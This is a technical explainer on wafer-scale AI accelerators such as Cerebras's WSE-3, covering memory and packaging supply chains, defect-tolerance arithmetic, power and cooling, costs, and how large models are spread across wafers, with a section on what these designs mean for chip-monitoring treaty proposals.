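# Wafer-scale chips as a way to build AI accelerators without stacked memory or interposers

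## Why AI chips use stacked memory, and what wafer-scale designs change

A wafer-scale chip is a processor that takes up most of a silicon wafer, the 300 mm disc from which chipmakers normally cut dozens of separate chips. The American company Cerebras sells them for AI, and Tesla built a related kind for its Dojo supercomputer. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, usually have one or a few large chips beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), connected by an interposer, a layer with very fine wiring.

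Few companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and few can join it to a processor. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would therefore have inspectors watch those companies. Some wafer-scale designs do without HBM, interposers, or both. Whether that weakens the proposals depends largely on whether such machines can train the most capable models.

### From wafer to die

A chip factory builds circuits on a wafer layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to print the pattern of a mask, called the reticle, onto one rectangular field of the wafer. It repeats this field by field until it has covered the wafer. The finest layers of today's processors need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

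*Network Design for Wafer-Scale Systems with Wafer-on-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* (Iff, Bonato and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest field as 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². This reticle limit caps the size of an ordinary chip. In the layouts the ETH Zurich group studied, a 300 mm wafer holds at most 66 full-sized fields.

Narrow strips without circuits, called scribe lines, separate the fields. Once the wafer is complete, the factory tests each rectangle, saws along the scribe lines and keeps the dies that work. Large dies fail more often than small ones because a stray fault is more likely to land on them. In *Cerebras*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) estimate that typically well below half of dense processors near the reticle limit pass. A manufacturer that keeps the wafer whole cannot discard the rectangles that fail.

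### SRAM and DRAM

Processors hold the data they are working on in SRAM, which uses the same kind of transistors as the logic and needs six of them for each bit. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor, accessed through a single transistor. It takes up much less room than SRAM, but it needs regular refreshing and its own production lines.

DRAM is much denser than SRAM. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, presented an SRAM in 2025 that stores 38.1 megabits per square millimetre on its 2 nm process. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports about 160 megabits per square millimetre for the DRAM dies in SK Hynix's HBM3, and nearly 300 for the company's ordinary DDR4 dies. Stacking widens the gap, since twelve layers of that HBM3 hold about fifty times as many bits as the SRAM over the same area of chip.

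SRAM has not been catching up either. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that TSMC's SRAM cell did not shrink between its 5 nm process and the later N3E. The 2 nm memory of 2025 uses a cell of the same size, 0.021 µm².

SRAM also costs roughly a hundred times as much per byte as DRAM, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*, while HBM costs at least three times as much as standard DDR5. These ratios are rough, and DRAM prices have risen steeply since late 2025.

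In return, SRAM is faster, because it lies among the arithmetic circuits and a chip can read many small banks of it at once. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) lists a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second for the 44 GB of SRAM on Cerebras's current engine and 8 terabytes per second for the HBM on Nvidia's B200 accelerator, a ratio of about 2,600 to 1. Part of that gap comes from size, since the wafer has nearly thirty times the B200's processor area, but its bandwidth per square millimetre of processor is still about ninety times higher.

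### How manufacturers build an HBM stack

HBM is a compromise that keeps the cheap, dense DRAM cell and makes up for some of the lost speed with a very wide connection to the processor. Most of the difficulty is in the vertical wiring.

Production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) starts with a DRAM wafer. Etching machines cut narrow holes into the silicon, and deposition and plating tools fill them with copper. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) will carry power and signals up the stack. A temporary bonder then fixes the wafer to a carrier, because a thinned wafer bends and breaks easily, and grinders thin it from behind until the copper shows. Other tools place microscopic solder bumps on both faces. Patel and colleagues describe the TSV equipment as the main bottleneck in converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM, and the industry now measures HBM capacity by TSV capacity.

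After sawing, a bonding machine stacks the dies on a base die that holds control logic. Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer in turn, while SK Hynix melts the solder of the whole stack in one pass. The vias are about 40 µm apart, so the bonder can be off by a few micrometres at most. SK Hynix's newest generation, HBM4, has more than 20,000 vias in a part measuring 12.8 by 11 mm, according to ServeTheHome's report on the company's talk, *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The company tests each finished stack before it is packaged with a processor.

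Taller memory stacks are more likely to contain a failed bond. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, a stack with eight bonds has a 92% chance of having no failures, and a stack with sixteen has an 85% chance.

The bonding machines have been a bottleneck too. Until late 2024 SK Hynix bought all its HBM bonders from one Korean firm, Hanmi. In April 2025, after SK Hynix placed a large order with a rival, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues judged that without the engineers, SK Hynix would have become unable to ship in a matter of months, if not weeks. Hanmi sent them back after SK Hynix placed a small new order.

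### How an interposer joins memory to processor

A stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, needs more than a thousand wires to the processor next to it. Neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package substrate can carry wires that close together, so the manufacturer puts an interposer underneath both parts. Most AI accelerators depend on TSMC's process for this, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

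Hu, Liang and colleagues describe TSMC's process in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*. A chip factory first makes the interposer on a separate wafer, with TSVs, several layers of wiring, and capacitors that steady the power supply. A bonder then places tested processor dies and tested HBM stacks side by side on this wafer, on bumps 30 to 60 µm apart. TSMC then thins the wafer from below to expose the TSVs, adds larger bumps, saws the modules apart and mounts each on a substrate.

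A silicon interposer can be larger than the reticle limit because TSMC stitches the patterns of several masks together. The standard version reaches up to about 3.3 times the limit, or 2,700 mm², according to TSMC's *CoWoS*. Beyond that size, a fault somewhere in the interposer becomes too likely. Larger packages use either a moulded layer with small embedded silicon bridges or a layer of polymer and copper.

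Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which Xie and colleagues treated as the current generation in May 2026, has eight 36 GB stacks of HBM around its processor. That puts 288 GB in one package, about six and a half times the SRAM on an entire Cerebras wafer. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that HBM accounts for around half the production cost of an AI chip. TSMC (2026) plans packages with about twenty stacks for 2028.

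### What training must keep in memory

To train a model, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters slightly, over and over. Meanwhile it has to store

- the weights, which are the parameters themselves;
- the gradients, one for each weight, which give the direction of its next adjustment;
- the optimizer state, which in the widely used Adam method consists of two running averages per weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares;
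- the activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the computer needs again when it works backwards through the model to find the gradients.

Everything except the activations grows in step with the number of parameters. In the usual recipe the arithmetic runs on 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. Adjustments are often so small that they would vanish in rounding at that precision, so the optimizer also keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight, and stores its two averages in 32 bits as well. For each parameter this gives

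2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (32-bit copy) + 4 (average gradient) + 4 (average squared gradient) = 16 bytes.

Kundu and colleagues give a range of 8 to 16 GB of memory per billion parameters, or 8 to 16 bytes per parameter. Training recipes that store the optimizer's numbers in fewer bits fall nearer the low end.

At 16 bytes per parameter, the 288 GB of memory in a Blackwell Ultra would hold the training state of 18 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need 56 such packages for its training state alone. Activations take additional memory, and the amount depends on the model's shape, the length of the texts and how many the machine processes at once. Engineers can save memory by discarding some activations and recomputing them later, which requires extra arithmetic.

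These bytes do not all need equally fast memory. The machine reads the weights on every pass through the model, but it accesses the optimizer's 12 bytes only once per weight adjustment. A processor with little memory of its own can therefore keep the optimizer's bytes in slower, cheaper DRAM some distance away, provided the connection is fast enough.

### Two ways to build at wafer scale

Cerebras leaves the wafer uncut. Neighbouring exposures overlap slightly, so wires cross the borders between them and the whole wafer works as one chip. A monolithic wafer-scale chip like this has SRAM built in, so it needs no HBM or interposer, though a large model still needs ordinary DRAM outside the wafer.

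In a system-on-wafer, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into dies, tests them, and wires the good ones together on a wafer-sized package. *TEMP* (2025), a study of how to spread AI models over such machines, favors this approach because it has better yield and allows different kinds of dies. Tesla's Dojo puts 25 dies of 645 mm² on one package. TSMC's process for this, InFO-SoW, needs no substrate or circuit board because the package itself carries the dies (3D InCites, *IFTLE 454 TSMC Exhibits Packaging Prowess at Virtual ECTC 2020*, 2020). InFO-SoW avoids CoWoS, but it is still advanced packaging from TSMC, which also supplies CoWoS.

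A system-on-wafer can also contain HBM. TSMC plans to combine processors and HBM in one wafer-sized package with SoW-X, a version based on CoWoS. It announced SoW-X for 2027 (TSMC, 2025) and has since moved it to 2029. The machine in *TEMP* has HBM in every die's footprint. *MoEntwine* (2025) describes designs in which DRAM modules surround the processor dies on a wafer-sized interposer. Machines like these would need more from the memory and packaging suppliers, so an inspector can't tell from the label "wafer-scale" alone whether a machine avoids stacked memory or interposers.

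Iff and colleagues study another variant, in which two patterned wafers lie face to face and each connects the fields on the other. Their results come from simulations.

Ordinary wafer-level packaging differs from wafer-scale chips, despite the similar name. The manufacturer packages many chips at once on a wafer-shaped carrier, then cuts them apart. Slides from IEEE, the engineers' association, show an example with 325 small packages on a single 300 mm carrier. TSMC has shipped its version, InFO, in high volume since 2016, for uses including phone processors.

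### The case for a checkpoint at the memory and packaging suppliers

An agreement to limit AI development needs a way to count the chips that could be used to break it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that the supply chain makes this possible for new chips. TSMC dominates CoWoS packaging, and no alternative has similar scale or yield. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, the stacked memory; only ASML makes EUV machines; and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic. They conclude that with so few sites to watch, inspectors could follow every AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that in the worst case governments could halt production.

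Others have built the same idea into draft agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and rely on the concentrated supply chain to keep new chips from disappearing. A related draft treaty appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The notes to its *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* suggest starting with HBM production, the fabrication of logic dies, and later steps such as packaging and testing. They also list a large HBM capacity as one feature that could help an inspector tell AI chips from other chips.

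In December 2024 the United States restricted sales to China of HBM and of equipment for making HBM and advanced packages, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The controls did not fully cut off China's supply. Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the month before the rules took effect, according to AI Frontiers. Patel and colleagues describe a trade in which buyers in China strip HBM from packages that they imported legally. They also expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to start mass production of an older HBM generation in 2025, so HBM may not come from only three firms for long.

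A monolithic wafer-scale chip may come from TSMC's factories like other AI chips, but it never passes through a CoWoS line and receives no HBM, so inspectors posted at those two steps would not see it. Inspectors elsewhere could not recognise it by its HBM either. Smaller chips can also leave out HBM. *The Inference Bottleneck* (TechInsights, 2026) reported that Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, a chip for running trained models, relies on SRAM instead. But each LPU has only about 500 MB, so it would take 88 of them to match the memory of one Cerebras wafer.

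Leaving out HBM and CoWoS removes two of the four bottlenecks on Koopmanschap and Barten's list, but advanced logic and the EUV machines needed to make it remain. TSMC makes Cerebras's current engine on its 5 nm process, part of the same family used for most other AI chips. According to the treaty notes, probably two or three plants can run it.

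## How Cerebras makes a whole wafer work despite defects

Cerebras's current chip, the WSE-3 (Wafer-Scale Engine 3), is a square of silicon about 215 mm on a side, roughly the largest that fits on a 300 mm wafer. No factory can make that much silicon without faults. Cerebras therefore divides the chip into very small identical processors, called cores, and includes spares to replace defective ones.

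### Building the WSE-3

TSMC starts a WSE-3 much as it does any other wafer on its 5 nm process. The lithography machine prints the same pattern 84 times in a 12 by 7 grid. Lal's *Cerebras WSE-3* reconstructs the layout from a Cerebras white paper and gives each printed field as 17 by 30 mm, or 510 mm², which is well below the reticle limit.

The scribe lines between fields normally hold test structures, but on the WSE-3 they carry wiring. TSMC extends the metal layers across them, as WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* explains. The wires are less than a millimetre long, so signals travel quickly and use little power. TSMC and Cerebras spent more than two years developing the technique, according to AIwire (2019).

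All 84 fields must be identical so that the wires leaving the right edge of one meet those on the left edge of the next. Together they form a single grid of cores covering 46,225 mm². *WaferTetris* (Du, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes each core as having an arithmetic unit, 48 kB of SRAM and a router connected to its four neighbours. About 900,000 of these cores give the chip its 44 GB of memory, which limits the size of the models it can hold.

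Engineers had tried to build chips like this for decades. The best-known attempt was by Trilogy Systems, co-founded by Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of IBM's System/360 mainframe, which tried in the early 1980s to build a mainframe from chips 2.5 inches on a side. Trilogy failed because it could not handle manufacturing faults, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Cerebras’s Giant Chip Will Smash Deep Learning’s Speed Barrier*. Cerebras gives a slightly different account, saying that the earlier approaches needed massive amounts of redundant circuitry. In its share prospectus, Cerebras (2026) said that every previous effort to commercialise wafer-scale chips had failed.

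### The chance of a perfect wafer

Suppose that faults land at random, with an average of D per square millimetre. A chip of area A then has DA faults on average. To find the chance that it has none, divide the chip into n tiny patches. Each patch has a fault with probability DA/n, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − DA/n)ⁿ. As the patches get smaller, this approaches

P(no faults) = e^(−DA).

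Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) uses a reported density of 0.001 faults per mm² for TSMC's 5 nm process. At that density, Nvidia's 814 mm² H100 die would average 0.814 faults, and its chance of having none is e^(−0.814), or about 44%. The WSE-3 would average 46 faults, and its chance of having none is e^(−46), or about 1 in 10²⁰.

The loss from each fault depends on how much silicon the maker has to switch off around it. Cerebras gives the area of a WSE-3 core as about 0.05 mm², so 46 faults on 46 different cores would cost

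46 × 0.05 = 2.3 mm².

Cerebras reports that the WSE-3 loses 2.2 mm² of silicon to defects. It compares this with a wafer of 72 dies the size of the H100, which would have 59 faults. Each fault would disable an H100 core of about 6.2 mm², so the loss would be 361 mm², or 164 times as much. This ratio somewhat favours Cerebras because the 72 dies contain more silicon than the WSE-3. Per square millimetre of chip, the ratio is about 130. Kundu and colleagues repeat the company's figures in their comparison.

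The core areas are also rough. At 6.2 mm² each, the 144 cores on an H100 would cover 893 mm², more than the whole die. The 970,000 cores on a WSE-3 would cover 48,500 mm² at 0.05 mm² each, also more than the whole chip. Lal's geometry gives 0.044 mm² per core. Even so, single faults do very little damage to a chip made of such small parts, provided that the rest of the chip can work around them.

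### Working around a faulty core

Even a tiny hole in the grid of cores would cause problems, because data travels from core to core and programs for the WSE-3 are written for a regular rectangle. Cerebras therefore gives the cores extra links that reach past their immediate neighbours.

Engineers test the finished wafer, record which cores are faulty, and use that record to configure the extra links to bypass each faulty core and bring in a nearby spare. The other cores keep their places in a logical grid that no longer quite matches their physical positions. Cerebras's patent on the method, *Processor element redundancy for accelerated deep learning* (Lie, James and colleagues, 2022), also covers faults found later in a data centre, so a spare could replace a core that fails in service.

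In Lal's simple model, each field has 170 rows of 68 cores, and 12 of the rows are spare. The extra links can jump over one dead core in a column but not two adjacent ones. A column also fails if it has more than 12 dead cores. If any of the 84 fields is beyond repair, the whole wafer is scrap.

These rules make it possible to estimate how many wafers survive. At 0.001 faults per mm², a core of 0.044 mm² has a 0.0044% chance of being faulty. The wafer has about 965,000 pairs of cores that sit one above the other in the same field. The expected number of pairs in which both are dead is therefore

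965,000 × 0.000044² ≈ 0.002,

and about 99.8% of wafers can be repaired. A column with more than 12 dead cores is so unlikely that it makes no difference.

Published statements about the actual yield conflict. AIwire reported in 2019 that Cerebras could use every wafer TSMC delivered, and Xie and colleagues estimated in 2026 that nearly 100% of wafers are good enough to go into a server. But Cerebras acknowledged in a 2025 article that even fault-tolerant chips "will not yield close to 100%" in practice, and its prospectus lists wafer yield among the factors that affect gross profit. Neither document gives a yield figure for the WSE-3.

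### Forty-six faults and 70,000 unused cores

Cerebras builds 970,000 cores into each WSE-3 and enables 900,000, leaving 70,000 unused. A simple calculation predicts 46 faulty cores, or about one for every 1,500 unused cores, so nearly all the unused cores should work.

Most of the gap consists of spare cores that Cerebras reserved when it designed the chip. WikiChip Fuse explained that, on the first WSE, Cerebras always sets these cores aside and disables any it doesn't need for repairs. A customer's program has to run on any WSE-3, so every wafer must offer the same grid, even if it has few faults. *TEMP* likewise describes the spare cores as a way to keep the mesh perfect.

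The spares also have to be close to the faults. A spare in one corner of the wafer can't easily stand in for a core in the opposite corner, so each field needs its own. Since the fields are identical, they all get the same number. Lal's 12 spare rows come to

12 × 68 × 84 = 68,544 cores,

which is close to the 70,000 that Cerebras leaves off.

That explains why the spares outnumber the faults, but not why Cerebras needs so many. Under Lal's rules, one spare row in each field would save about 85% of wafers at the reported fault density, and two would save more than 99%. The other ten rows would add almost no protection against scattered faults. The first WSE, made on an older 16 nm process, had only 1 to 1.5% of its cores in reserve, according to WikiChip Fuse. The WSE-3 reserves about 7%.

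Several things could explain the increase. Faults may come in clusters, or some cores may work but run too slowly or leak too much current. Cerebras may want a margin for cores that wear out, or the true fault density may be higher than 0.001. The company's public accounts don't establish which of these explanations apply or give the number of faulty cores on a typical wafer.

The position of the spares is uncertain too. Du and colleagues give the array as 762 by 1,172 cores, or 893,064 in all. Lal's layout would leave 816 by 1,106 after setting aside the spares. The real array is longer in one direction than that, so Cerebras can't be setting aside exactly the rows Lal describes.

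Nvidia enables 132 of the 144 cores on an H100, or 92%, while Cerebras enables 93% of those on the WSE-3. Software can leave many more cores idle. Du and colleagues report that about 862,500 cores are available to an application. They found that WaferLLM, a hand-tuned system for running language models on the wafer, left some 344,000 of those unallocated when it ran a model with 8 billion parameters. WaferLLM places work in rectangular blocks that do not fill the grid.

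### A factory with five times as many faults

TSMC's 5 nm process is mature, but a newer process or a less experienced factory might have 0.005 faults per mm², five times the figure above. The table compares the two densities for a wafer-scale chip and an 814 mm² die like the H100's.

| | 0.001 faults per mm² | 0.005 faults per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer-scale chip: expected faults | 46 | 231 |
| Chance of no faults | about 10⁻²⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
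| Core area lost | 2.3 mm² | 11.6 mm² |
| Wafers repairable under Lal's rules | 99.8% | 95% |
| 814 mm² die: expected faults | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Yield without spare cores | 44% | 1.7% |
| Yield with 12 spare cores, if the whole die is repairable | over 99% | over 99% |
| Yield with 12 spare cores, if a fault in the other half of the die is fatal | 67% | 13% |

Without spares, fewer than one in fifty of the large dies would work at the higher defect density. With spares, the yield depends on the parts of the die outside the cores. Cerebras notes that caches, memory controllers and internal wiring can take up to half of a chip, and that designers can make these parts fault-tolerant in other ways. If they did not, every fault there would be fatal, and the yield would be e^(−0.005 × 407), or 13%. Real GPUs fall between the last two rows.

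On these assumptions, the wafer tolerates defects well. Even 231 dead cores are a tiny part of the 70,000 in reserve, and the main danger is that two dead cores are adjacent. But Lal's rules assume that every field consists entirely of repairable cores. If some area U of the wafer instead holds circuits with no backup, any fault there would ruin the entire wafer, and the chance that none occurs is e^(−DU).

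If the unprotected area U were 1% of the WSE-3, or 462 mm², 63% of wafers would survive at the lower defect density and only 10% at the higher. To keep 90% of wafers, Cerebras would have to limit U to about 105 mm² at the lower density and 21 mm² at the higher. A monolithic wafer-scale chip is therefore still possible on a poor process, but it would have very little room for circuits that the designers couldn't duplicate.

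### Faults the simple model leaves out

The formulas above assume that faults occur independently, but a scratch or a badly processed patch can damage many neighbouring circuits at once. Yield engineers often allow for this by replacing e^(−DA) with (1 + DA/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means tighter clusters. With α = 2, the yield of the 814 mm² die without spares rises from 44% to about 51%, because more of the faults fall on dies that already have one.

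Clusters have the opposite effect on a repairable wafer because they put dead cores next to each other, where the extra links can't reach far enough to bypass them. Cerebras acknowledges that a cluster could overwhelm the fault-tolerant areas and disable the whole chip. Lal's model leaves clusters out, so its 95% figure at the higher density is probably too optimistic.

Power and clock circuits serve many cores at once, so a short circuit in the power supply or a break in the clock wiring could disable a whole region, which a few spare rows would not replace. Kundu and colleagues describe several voltage regulators for each field, which back each other up and let Cerebras control the fields separately. This redundancy protects against a failed regulator, but not necessarily against a fault in the silicon.

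A fault in the wiring between cores can cut off a working core, so Cerebras includes spare links. *TEMP* reports simulations of a different wafer-scale machine, which had no perfect mesh to start with and used software to move work around broken parts. It kept nearly 80% of its peak throughput with a quarter of its cores faulty. Throughput was more sensitive to broken links and collapsed when 35% of them failed. Although these fault rates are far higher than a working factory would produce, the results suggest that a maker could rely more on software and less on spares.

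Some cores work only at lower clock speeds. In August 2026 Cerebras announced the CS-4, a computer that runs the same 5 nm wafer design as its predecessor, the CS-3, at twice the clock speed. Cores that were fast enough for the CS-3 may be too slow for the CS-4, and replacing them could use up some of the spare cores. According to *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026), the company is still working on error recovery and on ways to use wafers with faulty cores and channels.

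### Custom masks for each batch

Xie and colleagues report another repair method, which Cerebras' 2025 article does not mention. Each batch of wafers gets its own masks for the upper metal layers, so the wiring can go around defective areas. They explain that wafers vary less within a batch than between batches.

It is not obvious how custom masks would help with random faults, such as those caused by dust, which occur in different places on each wafer. A mask prints the same wiring on every wafer in the batch and, if Cerebras uses a single mask per layer, in all 84 fields. Custom masks would make more sense for weak spots that recur throughout a batch, with the configurable links handling the scattered faults. This is a guess, but if it is right, some of the faults on a WSE-3 are systematic, and the Poisson formula does not describe them.

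The masks make the wafer more expensive. Xie and colleagues call the increase material but do not put a number on it.

### Power, cooling and the connector

An uncut wafer also needs a package that no supplier sold when Cerebras began. The WSE-3 has no interposer, but the assembly that replaces it is difficult in other ways.

Cerebras co-founder Gary Lauterbach told IEEE Spectrum that power was the hardest part, much harder than cooling or yield. The CS-3 supplies its wafer with 25 kW at about 1 volt, or about 25,000 amperes. Ordinary chips can take power from their edges, but on a wafer the resistance of the wiring would use up the voltage long before the current reached the middle. Cerebras therefore delivers the current vertically, from above.

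Twelve power supplies in the CS-3 provide about 50 volts. Circuit boards pass the power to 84 converter modules, one for each field, which lower the voltage to 1 volt right behind the wafer. The American company Vicor makes these modules specially for Cerebras.

The wafer, the circuit board and the copper cold plate expand by different amounts as they warm up. The mismatch is greatest at the edges, and over 215 mm it would break the joints of a conventional package or crack the silicon. Cerebras put a flexible connector between the wafer and the board to absorb the movement. It found no suitable existing material for the connector, so its engineers invented one, which took a year and a half.

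On the other side, the cold plate presses against the wafer without being fixed to it, so the two can slide as they expand. Water runs through fine channels in the back of the copper. The CS-3 needs about 100 litres a minute, or 4 per kilowatt, against 1.5 in the reference design for Nvidia's GB200 racks. The water also has to be colder, and Cerebras supplies it at about 21 °C, while Nvidia's racks accept water at up to 45 °C. Data centres for the CS-3 therefore need larger pumps and pipes, and Cerebras's site in Oklahoma has a large chiller plant.

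The board, connector, wafer and cold plate have to line up precisely and stay aligned through repeated heating. Cerebras does this assembly itself, and its *Building a Wafer-Scale Deep Learning Chip* describes custom machines for aligning and handling the parts. Kundu and colleagues judged that Cerebras had largely solved these problems, at considerable cost, but that long-term reliability still needed study.

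Cerebras has since redesigned much of the assembly. According to Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), the CS-4's converters sit about 0.5 mm from the wafer, with no circuit board in the last part of the path. In its launch announcement, Cerebras (2026) claims the new module has half as many components as the old one and uses 60% more automated manufacturing. Xie, Shan and Chu expect the parts to cost about the same per wafer as before, even though the new machine draws nearly twice the power.

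### What the defect handling costs

Xie and colleagues estimate that TSMC charges around $20,000 for a 5 nm wafer, and that the parts for a CS-3 and its companion server cost $450,000. On these estimates, the wafer accounts for about 4% of the cost of the parts.

The spare cores cost little, taking up roughly 7% of the silicon, or about $1,400 of the wafer's price. The chip's square shape wastes more of the wafer. By Cerebras's count, 72 GPU dies use 58,608 mm² of a wafer, while the WSE-3 uses 46,225 mm², about a fifth less.

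Testing adds an unknown amount to the cost. An ordinary manufacturer mostly needs to know whether a die passes, but Cerebras has to map the faults on every wafer and configure each wafer to match. The prospectus includes quality assurance in the cost of hardware but gives no separate figure for it.

Most of the $450,000 pays for components other than the wafer. Xie and colleagues think that Cerebras spends nearly as much on Vicor's power modules as it pays TSMC. The custom cooling and the chips that convert the wafer's signals for an ordinary network are also expensive. The total also includes a server with two processors and 6 TB of standard DRAM. The estimate was $350,000 before memory prices rose in late 2025, so at least $100,000 of the current figure is unrelated to making a whole wafer work.

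Given these proportions, if half of all wafers failed, the cost of parts would rise by only 4 or 5%, as long as Cerebras found the bad wafers before assembly. Each working wafer would cost another $20,000, plus masks and testing. The larger loss would be in output, since the same number of wafer starts would produce half as many machines.

The selling price is less certain. Kundu and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 million to $3 million for a CS-3. Cerebras reported $358 million of hardware revenue in 2025 and $205 million of hardware costs, or 57% of revenue. At a price of $2.5 million, costs would be about $1.4 million per machine, four times the estimate for parts before memory prices rose. Either Cerebras sells its machines for much less than $2 million, or labour, warranties and other expenses cost far more than the parts. Xie, Shan and Chu put 40 systems at a little over $20 million,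 or about $500,000 each, which suggests the lower price.

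## What fits in 44 gigabytes: Cerebras and a three-trillion-parameter model

At 4 bits per parameter, the 44 GB of SRAM on a WSE-3 can hold 88 billion parameters, but the largest models now have trillions. Cerebras therefore spreads one model over many wafers. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) explains how this works for Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The example covers inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. This takes far less memory than training because it needs no gradients or optimizer state.

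### Fitting Kimi K3 onto 59 wafers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through the model's layers in order, and the last layer's output determines the next token. Kimi K3 has 93 layers. At half a byte per parameter, its weights take 1.5 TB, and

1,500 GB / 93 ≈ 16 GB per layer.

The weights alone would fit on 47 wafers, at two layers per wafer. But the machine also has to store a KV cache for the 24 layers that use full attention, in which the model compares each new token with every earlier token in the request. The cache holds numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, so that the machine doesn't have to recompute them. It grows with the length of the request. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a state of fixed size.

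Chieng puts each full-attention layer on its own wafer and leaves the remaining 28 GB for the cache. The linear-attention layers go two to a wafer and take up 35 wafers, for a total of 59. Together the wafers have 2.6 TB of SRAM, and the weights fill 58% of it.

According to AMD (2026), which makes competing processors, Kimi K3 actually has 2.78 trillion parameters but takes up 1.56 TB, because some parts use 16-bit numbers. Two linear-attention layers still fit on a wafer.

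Keeping the layers strictly in order would take 70 wafers rather than 59. Kimi K3 repeats a pattern of three linear-attention layers and one full-attention layer. To reach 59, Cerebras would have to put the third linear layer of one group on the same wafer as the first linear layer of the next, so tokens would leave that wafer and later return to it. Chieng adds that Cerebras divides models more finely in production, so the actual number may differ from both.

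Most of Kimi K3's weights are idle at any moment, because nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only 16 of them. AMD counts about 103 billion active parameters per token, less than 4% of the total. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory, which is expensive SRAM on a Cerebras machine.

### How the KV cache limits simultaneous requests

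Kimi K3 compresses its cache to 576 numbers per token in each full-attention layer. Chieng assumes 8 bits for each number and requests of 256k (262,144) tokens. One request then takes

262,144 × 576 bytes ≈ 151 MB per layer,

and 28 GB has room for about 185 requests. Every full-attention wafer needs its own part of each request's cache, so 185 is the limit for all 59 wafers together. The linear-attention wafers have about 12 GB to spare, and AMD's figures imply that 185 requests would use only 2 or 3 GB of it. The rest can't relieve the other wafers, because the cache has to sit next to the layer that reads it.

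Cerebras uses pipeline parallelism, which runs the wafers like an assembly line. While one wafer works on a token for one request, the next wafer works on a token for another, and only activations pass between them. Keeping all 59 wafers busy requires at least 59 requests at once, and a limit of 185 allows about three per wafer.

Longer requests quickly use up this margin. Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens, and at that length only 46 requests would fit. If each request advances one token at a time, at least 13 of the 59 wafers would be idle at any moment.

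Typical requests are shorter. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found a median length of about 96,000 tokens. Roughly 500 requests of that length would fit. Nearly half of the requests were longer than 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026.

### The same money spent on GPUs

AMD runs Kimi K3 on a single server with eight of its MI355X GPUs. The weights take up 205 GB of each GPU's 309 GB of HBM, leaving about 104 GB. In AMD's layout, every GPU keeps a copy of the whole cache, so the server has room for at most 28 requests of 256k tokens. Seven such servers, with 56 GPUs, could hold slightly more requests than the 59 wafers. Xie and colleagues treat one wafer as costing about as much as 16 Nvidia GPUs. If AMD's GPUs are priced similarly to Nvidia's, 56 of them would cost about as much as four wafers.

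The wafers would generate text much faster, though. Xie, Shan and Chu expect the CS-4 to produce nearly 4,000 tokens per second for each user on frontier models, compared with about 100 for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs when they serve a reasonable number of users. Some customers pay several times the normal price for faster answers, and Cerebras serves this market.

Xie, Shan and Chu also estimate what DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need. About 20 Cerebras systems could run it with a million-token context, and about 40 could serve 256 requests at once. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* reports that Cerebras uses a similar number in practice, about 20 CS-3s, to run Kimi K2.6, the smaller predecessor of Kimi K3.

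| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Wafers | Share of SRAM filled by weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 0.5 TB | about 20 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, minimum | 1.6 trillion | 0.8 TB | about 20 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 256 requests | 1.6 trillion | 0.8 TB | about 40 | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 3 trillion | 1.5 TB | 59 | 58% |

In an earlier estimate for DeepSeek V4, Xie and colleagues compared 24 CS-3s with five racks of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, which cost about the same. The 24 wafers have just over 1 TB of SRAM. The five racks have about 100 TB of HBM, and any one of them could hold the whole model with more than 19 TB left for caches.

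In May 2026 the largest model in regular production on Cerebras's public cloud had only 120 billion parameters, and Xie and colleagues doubted that the machines could serve much larger ones economically. By August the machines were running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model. Xie, Shan and Chu expected OpenAI to limit its context on Cerebras to 256k tokens instead of the full million, to save cache memory. Cerebras can therefore serve frontier models despite the 44 GB limit, but the limit makes them expensive to serve.

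### Why the memory has stopped growing

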